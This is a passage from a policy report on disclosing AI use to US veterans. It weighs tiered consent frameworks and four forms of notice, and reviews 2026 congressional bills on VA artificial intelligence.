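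Stein and colleagues propose three levels instead. For low-risk tools, a hospital would publish a written notice. For most intermediate ones, it would tell the patient and get a simple yes, which they call assent. High-risk tools would require a full discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives, as would intermediate ones if refusing them would increase the patient's risk of harm. They classify AI note-takers as intermediate because the software records private conversations and its mistakes can affect later care. According to Bayer, the Minneapolis hospital promised to ask permission at each visit, which would meet the standard for assent.

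Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* criticises Mello and colleagues' framework for relying on human reviewers to catch errors while acknowledging that reviewers often defer to software. It also warns that hospitals with little capacity to assess AI will choose the category that requires no action. It cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of health care organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks.

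VA's record supports this criticism. Staff failed to correct the evidence-gathering software's mistakes in early high blood pressure claims, and VA put its chat tools under lighter safeguards without knowing how often clinicians used them for notes. Basing notice on a tool's risk is still the best approach, because patients would soon ignore notices if they got one for every tool. But VA should publish how it classified each tool and why, so that veterans' organisations and inspectors can challenge the classifications.

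Italy's law is broader, requiring disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has also required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. Italy's experience could eventually show whether patients pay attention to such frequent notices.

### Four ways to tell a veteran

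The form of notice matters as much as the choice of tools, because each form suits a different situation.

| Form | What the veteran learns | Cost to VA | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list | VA has a tool for this purpose | Small, since VA must publish the inventory anyway | Whether staff used the tool in this veteran's case |
| General letter or sign | A clinic or benefits office uses the tool, and roughly how it works | Small, but VA has to update it as tools change | Whether the tool was on that day, and veterans who do not read it |
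| Question at the appointment | The clinician wants to use the tool now, and the veteran can refuse | A little of the clinician's time at each visit | Tools that staff use afterwards, and all claims software |
| Label in the record or decision letter | AI helped to produce this document | Changes to software and templates, and some staff time | The chance to refuse, and AI that leaves no document |

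VA already uses three of the four. Charon's announcement for the Providence hospital, for example, shows a sign with a QR code that links to a video about the note-taker. A sign or letter suits patients who want time to think before the appointment, but they may not remember it months later. A QR code is little use to a veteran without a smartphone.

Only asking veterans gives them a choice when it matters. For a tool like the note-taker, asking takes little time. If the question takes 15 seconds and the software saves two minutes, asking uses an eighth of the time saved.

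VA does not systematically use labels. They would add the most for chat tools and disability claims, and they could be short. Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five disclosures, and the one most often ranked first was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It names the responsible doctor but does not mention AI, so VA would do better to replace "automated tools" with "an AI tool".

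A label cannot help a patient whom the suicide-risk model fails to flag, so a general letter would work better for that patient. VA would therefore need several forms of notice, but most veterans would see only a few: a question about recording, an occasional line in a note or decision letter, and perhaps one general letter a year.

### What has changed since July

A search on 6 December 2026 of news reports and bills in Congress found no new law or VA policy requiring that veterans be told about AI. Members of Congress or veterans' organisations may have asked for one in letters or testimony that the press did not cover.

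The closest response in Congress was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Veterans Act of 2026*, which Gregory Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, introduced in the House on 22 July, nine days after the subcommittee hearing on claims technology. The bill would have VA ask a federally funded research centre to evaluate the department's clinical AI, starting with at least five widely used or high-risk systems. According to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, the centre would report within a year. VA would then have 120 days to send Congress a plan to fix any problems, and GAO would review the evaluation and the plan within another 180 days.

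The bill is closer to what the VFW asked for than to what DAV requested. Evaluators would see contracts, validation studies, performance logs and incident reports, none of which are in the public inventory. The incident reports might be less useful than they sound, because VHA staff have had no AI category to choose when filing them. PRIA's summary mentions no duty to tell patients about AI, and the evaluation would not cover disability claims. PRIA has no listed cosponsors.

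Earlier proposals did not address notifying veterans either. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose to establish AI guardrails for VA in FY27 funding* (2026) described two amendments that House members offered in May. Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, wanted to bar VA from spending money to have AI make the final decision on a disability compensation claim. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a report on "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval.

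Gosar's amendment would mostly have confirmed what VA says it already does. It probably would not have affected the survivors' claims that VA software can grant on its own, because those claims are for a different benefit and the software follows fixed rules. Walkinshaw's report might have revealed AI that does not appear in the inventory, but it would have gone to Congress rather than to the affected veterans.

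In November two House members reintroduced a bill to speed up development of new technology for veterans' health care. *Bipartisan bill would codify VHA Office of Innovation as a federal lab* (Will, 2026) describes new powers for VHA to make deals with companies and universities but mentions no requirement to tell patients about the results. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so it has little time left to pass either this bill or Murphy's.

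Robles reported in September that VA has continued to expand the note-taker, which increases the number of patients whom clinicians should ask for permission. VA's most promising commitment on the chat tools is still its plan to write guidance with "transparency mechanisms" by April 2027. DAV and other organisations could press VA to define that phrase before it finishes the guidance.

VA does not appear to have announced any plan to include information about notice in its next inventory, and OMB did not ask for it on the last edition's form. OMB could add a question on whether, and how, an agency tells people about each high-impact tool. VA could also include that information voluntarily.
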